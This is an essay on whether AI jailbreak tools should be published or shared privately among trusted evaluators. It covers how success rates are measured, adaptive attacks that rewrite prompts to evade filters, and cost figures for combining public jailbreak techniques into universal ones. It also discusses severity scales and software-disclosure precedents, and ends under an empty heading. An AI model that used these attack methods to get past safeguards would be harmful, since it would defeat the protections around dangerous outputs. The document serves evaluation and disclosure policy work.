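# Sharing AI attack tools privately among trusted evaluators instead of publishing them

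## What an attack tool is and why evaluators need one

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards include training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and bans. Developers, government institutes and academics search for jailbreaks to test how well these safeguards hold. An attack tool is the reusable material from a successful search, which can include prompts, templates, code and settings. Its finders can publish it, keep it to themselves, or share it privately by giving it only to chosen recipients under restrictions. A trusted evaluator is a person or body permitted to receive unpublished attacks in order to test safeguards.

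### A schematic jailbreak

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and instructs it never to reveal the shop's recipes. A customer asks for the rye bread recipe and the chatbot refuses. She asks again, wrapping the request in different wording, and the chatbot prints the recipe, which makes that wording a jailbreak. If the same wording also gets her the supplier prices, the staff rota and anything else the chatbot should keep secret, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

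She tries W once on each recipe and gets 13 of the 20. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that get the blocked output, is 65%. The owner hears about W and adds a filter that recognises it. W now gets none of the recipes, and the owner announces a success rate of 0%. The customer works out what the filter detects, rewrites W to avoid it, and gets 12 recipes. Her new version is an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the defence being tested. This example is invented, but published defences have gone through much the same sequence.

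### What a success rate measures

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark built around 100 forbidden requests, defines the attacker's task formally. Given a model LLM, a harmful goal G and a judge that decides whether an answer meets the goal, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. The success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which goals are on the list, and which judge is used.

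The number of tries matters most, and papers often don't state it clearly. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1% and K is 392, that is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the 392 from a real study. That study sampled 392 answers per request for its own method but only one for a rival method, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an early Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The study that supplied these requests reported 88% for its best jailbreak, under a slightly different judge. A good part of an attack's apparent success may therefore come from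 repeated tries.

The list of requests can mislead too. Of that study's ten "harmful" requests about political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Judges also make errors, and these affect systems unevenly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two systems gives measured success rates of 46% and 60%, when the true rate is 50% for both. So an evaluator who receives an attack and its reported success rate also needs the number of tries, the request list and the judge to tell whether the attack is strong.

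### Why weak tests flatter a safeguard

Chao and colleagues ran four attacks against Llama-2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters, so its maker cannot patch the copies). The success rate was 0% for a popular hand-written template and for a method in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another. It was 3% for a method that optimises strings of characters and 90% for one that combines a prompt template with random search. An evaluator with only the first three attacks would have judged the model nearly safe.

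Newer models show the same spread. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models and used the same judge to score every result. On GPT-5.1, now an older OpenAI model, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9%, with half the attacks at zero and one at 82%.

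Testing errs in this direction because a model's real exposure is the success rate of the best attack anyone could mount, while a test finds only the best attack the tester has. Barring errors by the judge, the measured exposure can equal the real exposure but not exceed it. Adding an attack to the set can raise the measured exposure but not lower it. Chao and colleagues make the same point about prompts found on an undefended model, which give only a lower bound on the worst case when reused against a defended one.

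That bound can be far below the true value. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in text that a model will read. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% for most of them. For one defence, the rate rose from the 2% originally reported on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. A filter called PIGuard held up better than its peers but still failed 71% of the time. These figures don't measure an ordinary misuser's chances of success, because the team deliberately allowed itself large computing resources and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. They do show that the earlier near-zero rates had more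 to do with how the defences were tested than with how well they worked.

Strong attacks take a lot of resources to make. Work by Nasr and colleagues included an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Few evaluators can organise such a competition for every model they test, and the main reason to share attack tools is that evaluators can then use attacks others have already developed.

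But borrowing has a limit, because an attack set (a collection of attacks used together to test safeguards) is a static test once its prompts are fixed, however strong they were when written. Nasr and colleagues warn against static tests. How much a recipient gains therefore depends on exactly what the sender shares.

### The kinds of attack material

Someone who finds a successful attack can share as little as a general description of it. *ADVERSA* (2026) gives the broad framings that worked, such as presenting a request as academic, but omits the exact wording. This shows developers where to look and other researchers that a weakness exists. It also gives misusers a hint, and its usefulness depends on their skill and the software they have.

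Software has become much better at turning jailbreak papers into working attacks. Fang and colleagues built a set of AI agents that does this in 28 minutes on average, without human work. For five attacks, the mean success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper's text and 86.3% when they also had the original code. The gap was about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and nearly 49 for one with elaborate supporting machinery. The five were not a random sample, and a full paper often prints its templates, so the text alone provides far more than a general description. Still, eight attacks in the larger set had no usable official code, and the rebuilt versions had success rates between 75% and 96%. Withholding the code seems to offer little protection when a detailed paper is published.

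Sample outputs are the answers that a jailbroken model gave. A second party can use them to check that the attack worked and that the judge scored it sensibly, but not to rerun the attack. For most requests, they are the safest evidence to share. But if the request is on a truly dangerous subject, the answer itself is hazardous, and sharing it spreads the harm even if the attack stays private.

Exact prompts work immediately and require no skill. A developer can use them to confirm that a patch holds, and an evaluator can use them to compare two models on identical inputs. They also go out of date quickly. The hand-written template that scored 0% on Llama-2 scored 90% on Vicuna, another open-weight model, and 0% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular.

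Automated attack code generates new prompts for each new target, so it is the closest thing to an adaptive attack that people can share. That makes it the most useful kind of attack tool, both for evaluators and for people who want to misuse a model.

### Publish, keep or share privately

| | Developers | Evaluators | Other researchers | Misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Learn of the attack and can patch the models they host | Can run it and check one another's results | Have the same access as evaluators | Have it too, and can go on using it against open-weight models |
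| Keep | Learn nothing unless the finder reports it | Cannot test with it, apart from the finder | See a claim they cannot check, or nothing | Gain nothing until someone rediscovers the attack |
| Share privately | Get a warning and a test case, if they are recipients | Get a strong test, if they are recipients | See a summary at most | Gain nothing unless the attack leaks |

Rediscovery here means finding the same attack without having been told of it. Because rediscovery is possible, keeping an attack secret never removes the weakness behind it.

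Actual cases often mix the three. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) is a publication with notice. Its authors informed OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026 and submitted the paper while the disclosure process was still running. They also provide a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can reproduce the work.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) is a case in which a team withheld its findings, stating that it was "not releasing our findings for now" to give OpenAI and Anthropic time. The team wrote to safety researchers whose addresses it had found on Anthropic papers, and one answered. It also sent a full transcript to OpenAI's support staff, who thanked the team and passed it on internally. This limited response from two of the largest developers suggests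 that a finder who prefers not to publish may struggle to find anyone to share with.

*ADVERSA* comes closest to private sharing. Researchers can ask the author for the full material to replicate the results, and summaries of two withheld test objectives are available to "verified AI safety researchers". The author did not notify any developers before publication, reasoning that the framings were already widely known.

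### The case for publication

JailbreakBench reports that many jailbreak papers were impossible to reproduce because researchers withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or relied on commercial models that change over time. It therefore releases the prompts, the models' responses, the judge's verdicts and the settings for each attack. It gives three reasons for thinking this is safe. The code for most jailbreaks is already public, so people who want to misuse models can generate their own prompts. Most of the information requested in the benchmark is available through a search engine. Developers can also train models on the released prompts to make them more resistant.

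Robey, a lead author of the benchmark, makes a more general argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). He holds that it is "fundamentally safer and easier to defend against well-understood threats" than against closed or proprietary ones, though he grants that not everyone will agree. Some evidence supports him. The famous template stopped working on OpenAI's models, probably because everybody knew it, and other research groups, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the benchmark's material within two months of its preliminary release. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defend publishing their own methods on similar grounds, arguing that without capable public tools, people will deploy defences that only appear robust.

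The three specific reasons are weaker than the general one. The fact that most attack code is already public supports releasing those public attacks, but not new ones. The search-engine argument suits a request for a phishing email, which is the sort of thing on the benchmark's list, but it fails where a model can supply what a search cannot. As for training on released prompts, Nasr and colleagues broke all three of the defences they tested that had learned from known attacks, one of them in 100% of cases. Even with JailbreakBench, leading AI companies saw the prompts and results before the public did.

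### The case against

The obvious objection to publishing an attack tool is that people could misuse it. Running a published prompt takes no expertise, and if the target is an open-weight model, later patches won't reach the copies already in circulation. Fang and colleagues concede that their system, which reduces the work of rebuilding an attack, may make attacks easier for misusers as well as testers. How much this matters depends on the harm the attack makes possible, which severity scores try to measure.

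The other objection to publishing an attack is that it makes the attack less useful for measurement, even if no misuser ever reads the paper. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), whose *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds its attacks, point out that developers can train against open prompts and tune their models to an open judge, which raises the score without making the model more robust. For example, when the bakery's filter blocked the known wording of W, the measured rate fell from 65% to 0%, but a small rewrite still got 12 recipes out of 20. This can happen even if a developer doesn't intend to cheat, since published prompts can end up in training data through ordinary collection. The damage is worst for the attacks that evaluators most want to keep using.

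### Four questions for a private arrangement

Private sharing is meant to let evaluators run a strong test without giving the attack tool to people who would misuse it or showing developers in advance what they will be tested on. Whether a given arrangement succeeds depends on the answers to four questions.

- Can others reproduce the results? If a laboratory reports that its model withstood an attack set that nobody outside the circle has seen, readers have only its word and that of the other recipients. Independent reproduction, meaning confirmation by people who do not depend on those who first reported the result, needs some route to the material.
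- Who is excluded? Every restriction keeps out some misusers and also some competent researchers who lack the right employer or contacts.
- Does it leak? A shared attack can reach outsiders through theft, carelessness or a breach of terms, and each new recipient adds another place where that can happen.
- Does it go stale? Developers who receive an attack will patch against it, as they should, and from then on a low success rate may show only that they have seen the test.

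## Deciding whether to publish an attack or share it privately

Someone who has just found an attack can decide whether it needs to be shared privately by asking six questions in order. The earlier answers sometimes make the later questions unnecessary.

1. How much harm does the attack enable beyond what existing tools allow? If the answer is none, the finder can publish.
2. How broadly does it work? A misuser gains more from an attack that covers every step of a harmful project than from one that covers a single step.
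3. Can the developer patch it? If so, waiting for the patch protects people.
4. Does it work on open-weight models? If so, waiting for a patch achieves less.
5. How soon will others find it? Secrecy helps only until a misuser has the same attack or an equally good one.
6. What does science lose if the attack stays private? The answer determines how much of the work the finder should publish anyway.

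### Scoring the harm

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the harm a jailbreak makes possible, after a US export-control order over a reported jailbreak had taken its Claude Fable 5 model offline. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

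- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond scanners, public exploit kits and other tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the output mixes good answers with bad ones, the score drops, because the attacker needs expertise to sort them. At zero the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
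- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the recipe into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily a misuser can get the recipe. A public technique gets the full score. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step for techniques that ordinary testing would turn up.

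A jailbreak's score on the capability axis depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

In this hypothetical example, a specialist team spends three months developing an attack that gets a hosted model to give near-expert help with most kinds of intrusion. Users need some practice to make the attack work. The scores below are illustrative and assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

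| | Kept confidential | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

The four extra points come entirely from the finder's decision to publish. A confidential attack can never score higher than the same attack published, so the scale on its own always favours secrecy. None of its axes measures the benefits of publication, such as warning other developers or letting outsiders check a result, so the scale can't settle the choice, whoever drafted it.

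The CJS scale can still show how much harm publishing could add. If the capability gain is zero, or the technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public, publishing adds nothing to the score. When publishing does raise the score, a one-level increase adds the most harm at the top of the scale. Suppose each level is three times as serious as the last, so that CJS-1 stands for 3 units of harm and CJS-4 for 81. Publishing an attack would then add 6 units if it raised the score from CJS-1 to CJS-2, and 54 if it raised the score from CJS-3 to CJS-4.

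Other scales treat publicity differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores how many vendors and models a technique affects, how many subjects it can be applied to, and how dangerous the output is. Publication doesn't change the score, because discoverability isn't part of it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes a diffusion axis that runs from a single sophisticated team, through groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and finally an openly published prompt. This scale suits the decision better than a choice between secret and public, because a finder can publish a description of a technique but withhold the prompts. CNAS also wants US government bodies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and authorise their disclosure, which would take part of the decision away from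 the finder.

### Who does the scoring

Developers have an interest in these scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies tend to understate severity because a serious jailbreak embarrasses a firm that advertises its safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are. However, a developer that wants a finder to stay quiet also has a reason not to call the attack minor, because doing so weakens its case for secrecy. If a developer says that an attack is minor but must stay secret, the finder should ask for a second opinion.

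Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, compares Anthropic's scale to software vendors scoring their own flaws. It recommends that an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that writes software security guidance, manage the scoring instead, though its author is a founding member of the OWASP scoring project it recommends. The article also notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws. CVSS does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Context matters for jailbreaks too, since the same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's servers.

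The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since published version 1.0 of an industry-wide rating framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework has four axes much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3. A technique that anyone can look up gets 3 for ease of discovery, and one that takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure to find gets 0. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. A common scale would at least stop developers from grading the same attack by different rules, although its drafters still make the models whose jailbreaks it rates.

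### Whether anyone can fix it

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024), a security researcher who has broken many published defences, bases the decision largely on whether a fix is possible. He argues that someone who finds an ordinary website bug should report it to the owner and wait, because the owner can fix it within days and nobody is exposed afterwards. Someone who breaks a widely used cipher should publish quickly, because no update can protect encrypted files that other people have already copied, and waiting only means that more people will go on trusting the cipher. Between these extremes, the harder the flaw is to patch, the stronger the case for publishing quickly.

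Carlini has followed this rule with AI systems. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to patch it. He published an attack on Glaze, a tool that adds noise to artists' images to spoil them as training data, without waiting for a patch. Artists can't update images that strangers have already downloaded, and every day of delay would have led more artists to rely on the tool.

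Sources disagree about whether jailbreaks can be patched. Google has stated that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that a US government testing centre confirmed this. The same article describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. So a developer can usually patch a particular jailbreak on a model it hosts, but it can't prevent all jailbreaks.

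Carlini had a similar problem with browser extensions early in his career. He reported the individual flaws, let the developers fix them, and then published, because other programmers would otherwise have kept making the same mistake. That sequence suits most jailbreaks of hosted models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour a similar approach, a time-limited embargo during which the finder can still tell other affected companies. They consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed.

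Carlini's rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, because it depends on who gets hurt. Publicity protects people who rely on a broken cipher or on Glaze, since they can stop using it once they know. If a jailbroken model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may never have used the model and can't avoid the harm by giving it up. Yet read literally, the rule means that a jailbreak of an open-weight model should be published immediately, because no patch will ever reach the copies in circulation.

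One of Carlini's own cases also supports withholding some attacks. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could alter other students' enrolment, and he kept quiet for four years. The attack would have been trivial to copy, a fix would have taken a long time, and students had to use the system. All three conditions can hold for a dangerous jailbreak of an open-weight model. Carlini also accepts that a finder may have to hold back when publication would get someone killed. Anthropic's scale also favours caution, since the lack of a near-term fix is one reason to raise a jailbreak's final level.

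There are also arguments for publishing. A company choosing a model needs to know that the model's safeguards fail, though a warning that leaves out the details of the attack will often be enough. Some open-weight models are also so weak that one more attack would make little difference. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which hidden instructions took control of an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Those attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so the results are only indirect evidence.

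### How soon others will find it

Estimates of how often software flaws are rediscovered differ a good deal. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) for RAND and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. The exploits had an average lifetime of 6.9 years. Also in 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year.

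The gap probably comes largely from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart had access to a private stock of working exploits and could see a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. Herr and his co-authors counted duplicate reports of bugs, often in products that many people were already searching.

If the chance of rediscovery in each period is a constant r, the share of secrets that someone else knows after t periods is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The table shows illustrative results from this formula for the two software estimates and an assumed rate for jailbreaks.

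| Chance of rediscovery | Known to someone else within six months | Time until half are known |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 3% | 12 years |
| 15% to 20% a year (Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 8% to 11% | 3 to 4 years |
| 10% a month (assumed for jailbreaks) | 47% | 6.6 months |

Nobody measured the 10%, but there are reasons to expect jailbreaks to spread faster than software flaws. Many require only ordinary language and access to a chatbot, so far more people can look for them. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes people finding techniques on 4chan, developing them together on Discord and selling them on Telegram. Experts can also find jailbreaks quickly. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Carlini once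 published a method for stealing part of a hosted language model, and another team that had found it independently published a week later. That attack was not a jailbreak, but it shows that a finder may have little time before someone else publishes.

Better safeguards should slow this down. CNAS also cites an Anthropic defence that went through more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts in early 2026 without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The rate therefore varies between models, and someone who spent three months finding an attack has more reason to expect it to stay secret for a long time than someone who spent an afternoon.

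A delay is of some use to a finder who is only waiting for a patch, even at the fast rediscovery rate of 10% a month. At that rate, the chance that someone else has found the attack is about 27% by the end of Carlini's 90 days and 72% after a year, not counting leaks. A short embargo is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent one, unless the attack is unusually hard to find.

### What public techniques can already do

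Rediscovery rates understate the problem in one respect, because a misuser can use any attack that works as well as the original. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, tested how easily an attacker could build one from public material. It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. It then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

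| | Random search | Expert-guided search | Total | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The harm added by publishing an attack therefore depends heavily on the model. Another published attack on Grok 4.5 would save a capable misuser about $58. A working attack on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be worth far more, because FAR.AI searched for one and found none with the money it spent.

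Those zeros apply only to this search. CNAS notes that the UK institute had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges, and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. So the best-defended models can resist the public techniques and still be vulnerable to attacks that skilled teams develop. Private sharing makes the most sense for those attacks.

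Expertise also made a large difference on the weaker models. If each success in the table is a separate combination, 77% of the expert-guided attempts on Grok 4.5 produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 6% of the random ones. Publishing which public techniques work well together would give readers much of that expertise, even if the paper contained no new technique. A combination may therefore be harmful to publish even when all its parts are already public.

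*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's account of the project, argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. If one of those models can give the same help, a jailbreak of a stronger model has no capability gain on Anthropic's scale, and the finder can publish it. This holds only for tasks the weaker model can do, which counting jailbreaks doesn't measure. In WIRED, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objects that FAR.AI's results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why two competitors withstood the same search.

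### What science loses

Some researchers think that most new jailbreak papers add little. A typical paper takes a known weakness, such as a model's tendency to play a role or read encoded text, then finds another role or code and reports a success rate a few points higher. Reviving a patched attack with a small change also teaches little, because it is already well known that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. These researchers think a paper is worth publishing if it breaks a defence that people had good reason to think robust, or if it examines a kind of system that nobody has attacked before.

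Defenders of routine papers argue that researchers are poor judges of how much their own work will matter, and that such papers bring in new people and build knowledge that may lead to larger findings. Others see progress because deployed systems have become harder to break. The critics answer that much of this difficulty comes from hidden layers of protection around closed models, which make it harder for outsiders to tell what has improved.

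If the critics are right, the decision about a minor variant of a public attack becomes even easier. Keeping it private does little harm to science, and releasing it usually does little harm to safety. Evaluators may still want to keep it private as a test that developers haven't trained against. The decision is harder for attacks that expose a new weakness, because other researchers can learn the most from them but they are also the most useful to people who would misuse them.

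A finder can often explain why a safeguard failed, which is what other researchers need most, without publishing the working prompts that a misuser mainly needs. *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* is one example. The finder discovered a jailbreak in August 2025 while building tools to monitor AI systems, began reporting it in September to developers that had a reporting route, and later published a limited version. The finder worried that even this might be enough for someone to reconstruct a similar attack, which is reasonable given how often Fang and colleagues' agents could rebuild an attack from a paper alone. A finder who plans to publish only the explanation could first test whether similar agents can rebuild the attack from the draft.

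## How software security shares unpublished flaws and malware samples

A finder who decides to share an attack privately needs recipients, a channel and terms. Software security has had working arrangements of this kind for decades. Microsoft warns the makers of security products about flaws shortly before it patches them. Linux distributors and the CERT Coordination Center hold flaws under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, while developers prepare fixes. Anti-virus firms exchange malware samples with one another and the laboratories that test their products. This exchange is the closest precedent for sharing attacks among AI evaluators.

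### Microsoft's early warnings

Attackers can study a security update to learn which flaw it fixes, then attack computers whose owners haven't installed it yet. Security products can block such attacks if their makers know what to look for. Van Horenbeeck (2012), writing for Microsoft, recalled that security vendors used to release detection hours or days after an update came out. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, gives them a head start. Microsoft's *Security through collaboration*, a post about the launch, said the program was created because attackers were developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) much faster than before.

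To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that it can keep the data safe. It must offer a commercial product that protects Microsoft's customers, and it must build its own protections from the guidance. The product must block attacks, not just detect them. Microsoft excludes companies that make or sell attack tools, including penetration-testing software.

Partners receive technical details of the flaws, along with malicious web addresses and file fingerprints. Occasionally they also get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. How early the guidance arrives depends on the partner's tier.

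| Tier | Partners | Notice before the update | If the update comes out at noon on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Companies that a law or policy obliges to report flaws to others | 6 hours | 6 a.m. on Tuesday |
| Entry+ | Companies with no such obligation | 24 hours | Noon on Monday |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | Experienced partners that share threat data | 5 days | Noon on the previous Thursday |
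| Validate | Invited partners that test the guidance itself | No published time | |

According to Microsoft's summary, all newcomers start in Entry, but according to its longer description, those without a reporting obligation start in Entry+.

Microsoft gave partners 24 hours' notice until 2013, when it raised the period to three business days, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). By 2024 it was giving qualified partners five days. More notice lets a vendor test its protections properly but leaves more time for a leak, so Microsoft now reserves the longest notice for partners with a good record.

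Some countries require companies to report flaws they learn of, and an NDA doesn't override the law. Microsoft still admits companies from those countries to its Entry tier, but it gives them only general information, no proof-of-concept code, and so little notice that anyone they told would have only a few hours to use it.

Partners also have to show that they use the material. They send Microsoft feedback on the data ten days after each update, and thirty days after the update they report which flaws they built protections against and how those protections performed. Partners that don't meet the requirements risk suspension or expulsion. Microsoft's *MAPP update* announced the removal of one partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its NDA.

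### Embargoes among Linux distributors

Many organisations package and distribute the same open-source code. If one of them releases a fix first, attackers learn of the flaw while everyone else's users are still exposed. The linux-distros mailing list, which the security project Openwall runs, lets a finder warn these organisations together. It had 21 members in May 2025, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and a Microsoft team. A sister list adds FreeBSD and a few other systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* lays down the procedure:

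1. The finder considers telling the developers of the affected software first, so that a fix is ready. For flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, this step is compulsory and the finder waits for the fix.
2. The finder emails the list, preferably in encrypted form, and proposes a publication date. The embargo can last 14 days at most, and Openwall prefers less than seven.
3. Members prepare fixes. They can tell only those colleagues who need to know, and they can't ship an unexplained fix to customers early, because the fix itself could give the flaw away.
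4. On the agreed date the finder posts a public account with enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too.
5. If the finder also shared an exploit that isn't essential to the account, it can stay private for longer. Openwall encourages finders to publish it 1 to 30 days later and suggests matching the delay to the time others would need to write their own.

To join Openwall's private list, an organisation must have at least a year's public history of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming known. Openwall reasons that a slow distributor's users would gain little from advance notice. The organisation must also serve users outside itself, and someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in Openwall's public list, must vouch for it. The discussion of each application is public, so outsiders can see who wants access and object.

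Members take on tasks in return for access. Openwall assigned Ubuntu to test proposed patches and Amazon to watch public channels for leaks and rediscoveries, with other members as backups. A member that leaks a flaw must urgently tell the finder and the list, investigate, and report the extent of the leak and its plans to prevent another. The policy sets no penalty beyond these duties.

Openwall also publishes a log of every embargo. It lists 139 reports so far for 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. A number of entries exceed the 14-day limit. The longest, at 58 days, was for a report described as "AI slop" in the eventual public posting. The log overstates how long some of the reports over the limit stayed secret, because it counts the days until a posting on Openwall's public list, even if the news came out elsewhere first. For example, it shows 32 days for a flaw in the text tool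 GNU sed, although a public notice had appeared after 11.

Embargoes can also end early. In May 2026 the person who found Dirty Frag, a flaw that let ordinary users take over machines running any major Linux distribution, asked for five days of secrecy. The flaw was public within four hours. A week later, another kernel flaw that list members had expected to keep secret until 20 May also became public in under four hours.

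A public fix can reveal an unpublished flaw. The blogger jefftk, in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes how a Linux developer told a closed list how serious a flaw was while repairing it in public. An outsider noticed the change, worked out what it meant and announced it, which ended the embargo.

Some maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worthwhile for flaws found with AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who is tempted to assume that anyone can easily find what a language model has found, and to stop treating such reports as secret. Coopersmith adds that other maintainers receiving large numbers of reports seem to agree. The log only partly supports this view. Finders brought 22 embargoed reports to the list in July, up from three in January, so many of them still think a week of secrecy is useful. But if AI tools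 caused much of that increase, other people with the same tools may be finding the same flaws.

### CERT/CC's deadline

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates fixes for many kinds of software and can notify several vendors at once. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, half the time Carlini gave OpenAI, whether or not a patch exists.

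A case begins when a finder sends in a report. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the affected vendors and starts planning publication. If a vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and warn other companies that build on its products. At the end of the 45 days, CERT/CC publishes a Vulnerability Note that credits the finder. The note can include a statement from a vendor that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment.

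CERT/CC can shorten the deadline if there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or extend it if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It negotiates the timing with vendors but makes the final decision itself.

Before publishing a flaw, CERT/CC shares it with people it trusts who can contribute to the solution. They can include vendors whose products don't have the flaw, outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites that it thinks are at risk. This group is wider than the linux-distros list and depends more on CERT/CC's judgement. They share information on a web platform called VINCE, and according to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, a vendor without an account can't see the reports or take part.

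CERT/CC's policy has no penalty for recipients who leak. It puts pressure on vendors, who know that CERT/CC will publish a flaw even if they do nothing. CERT/CC argues that when finders see no responsible body disclosing flaws, they often feel they have to publish on their own to force a fix. Jailbreak finders have the same complaint about developers that don't answer. FLARE-AI, a reporting channel for AI flaws, now sends reports to CERT/CC.

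### Malware samples and the WildList

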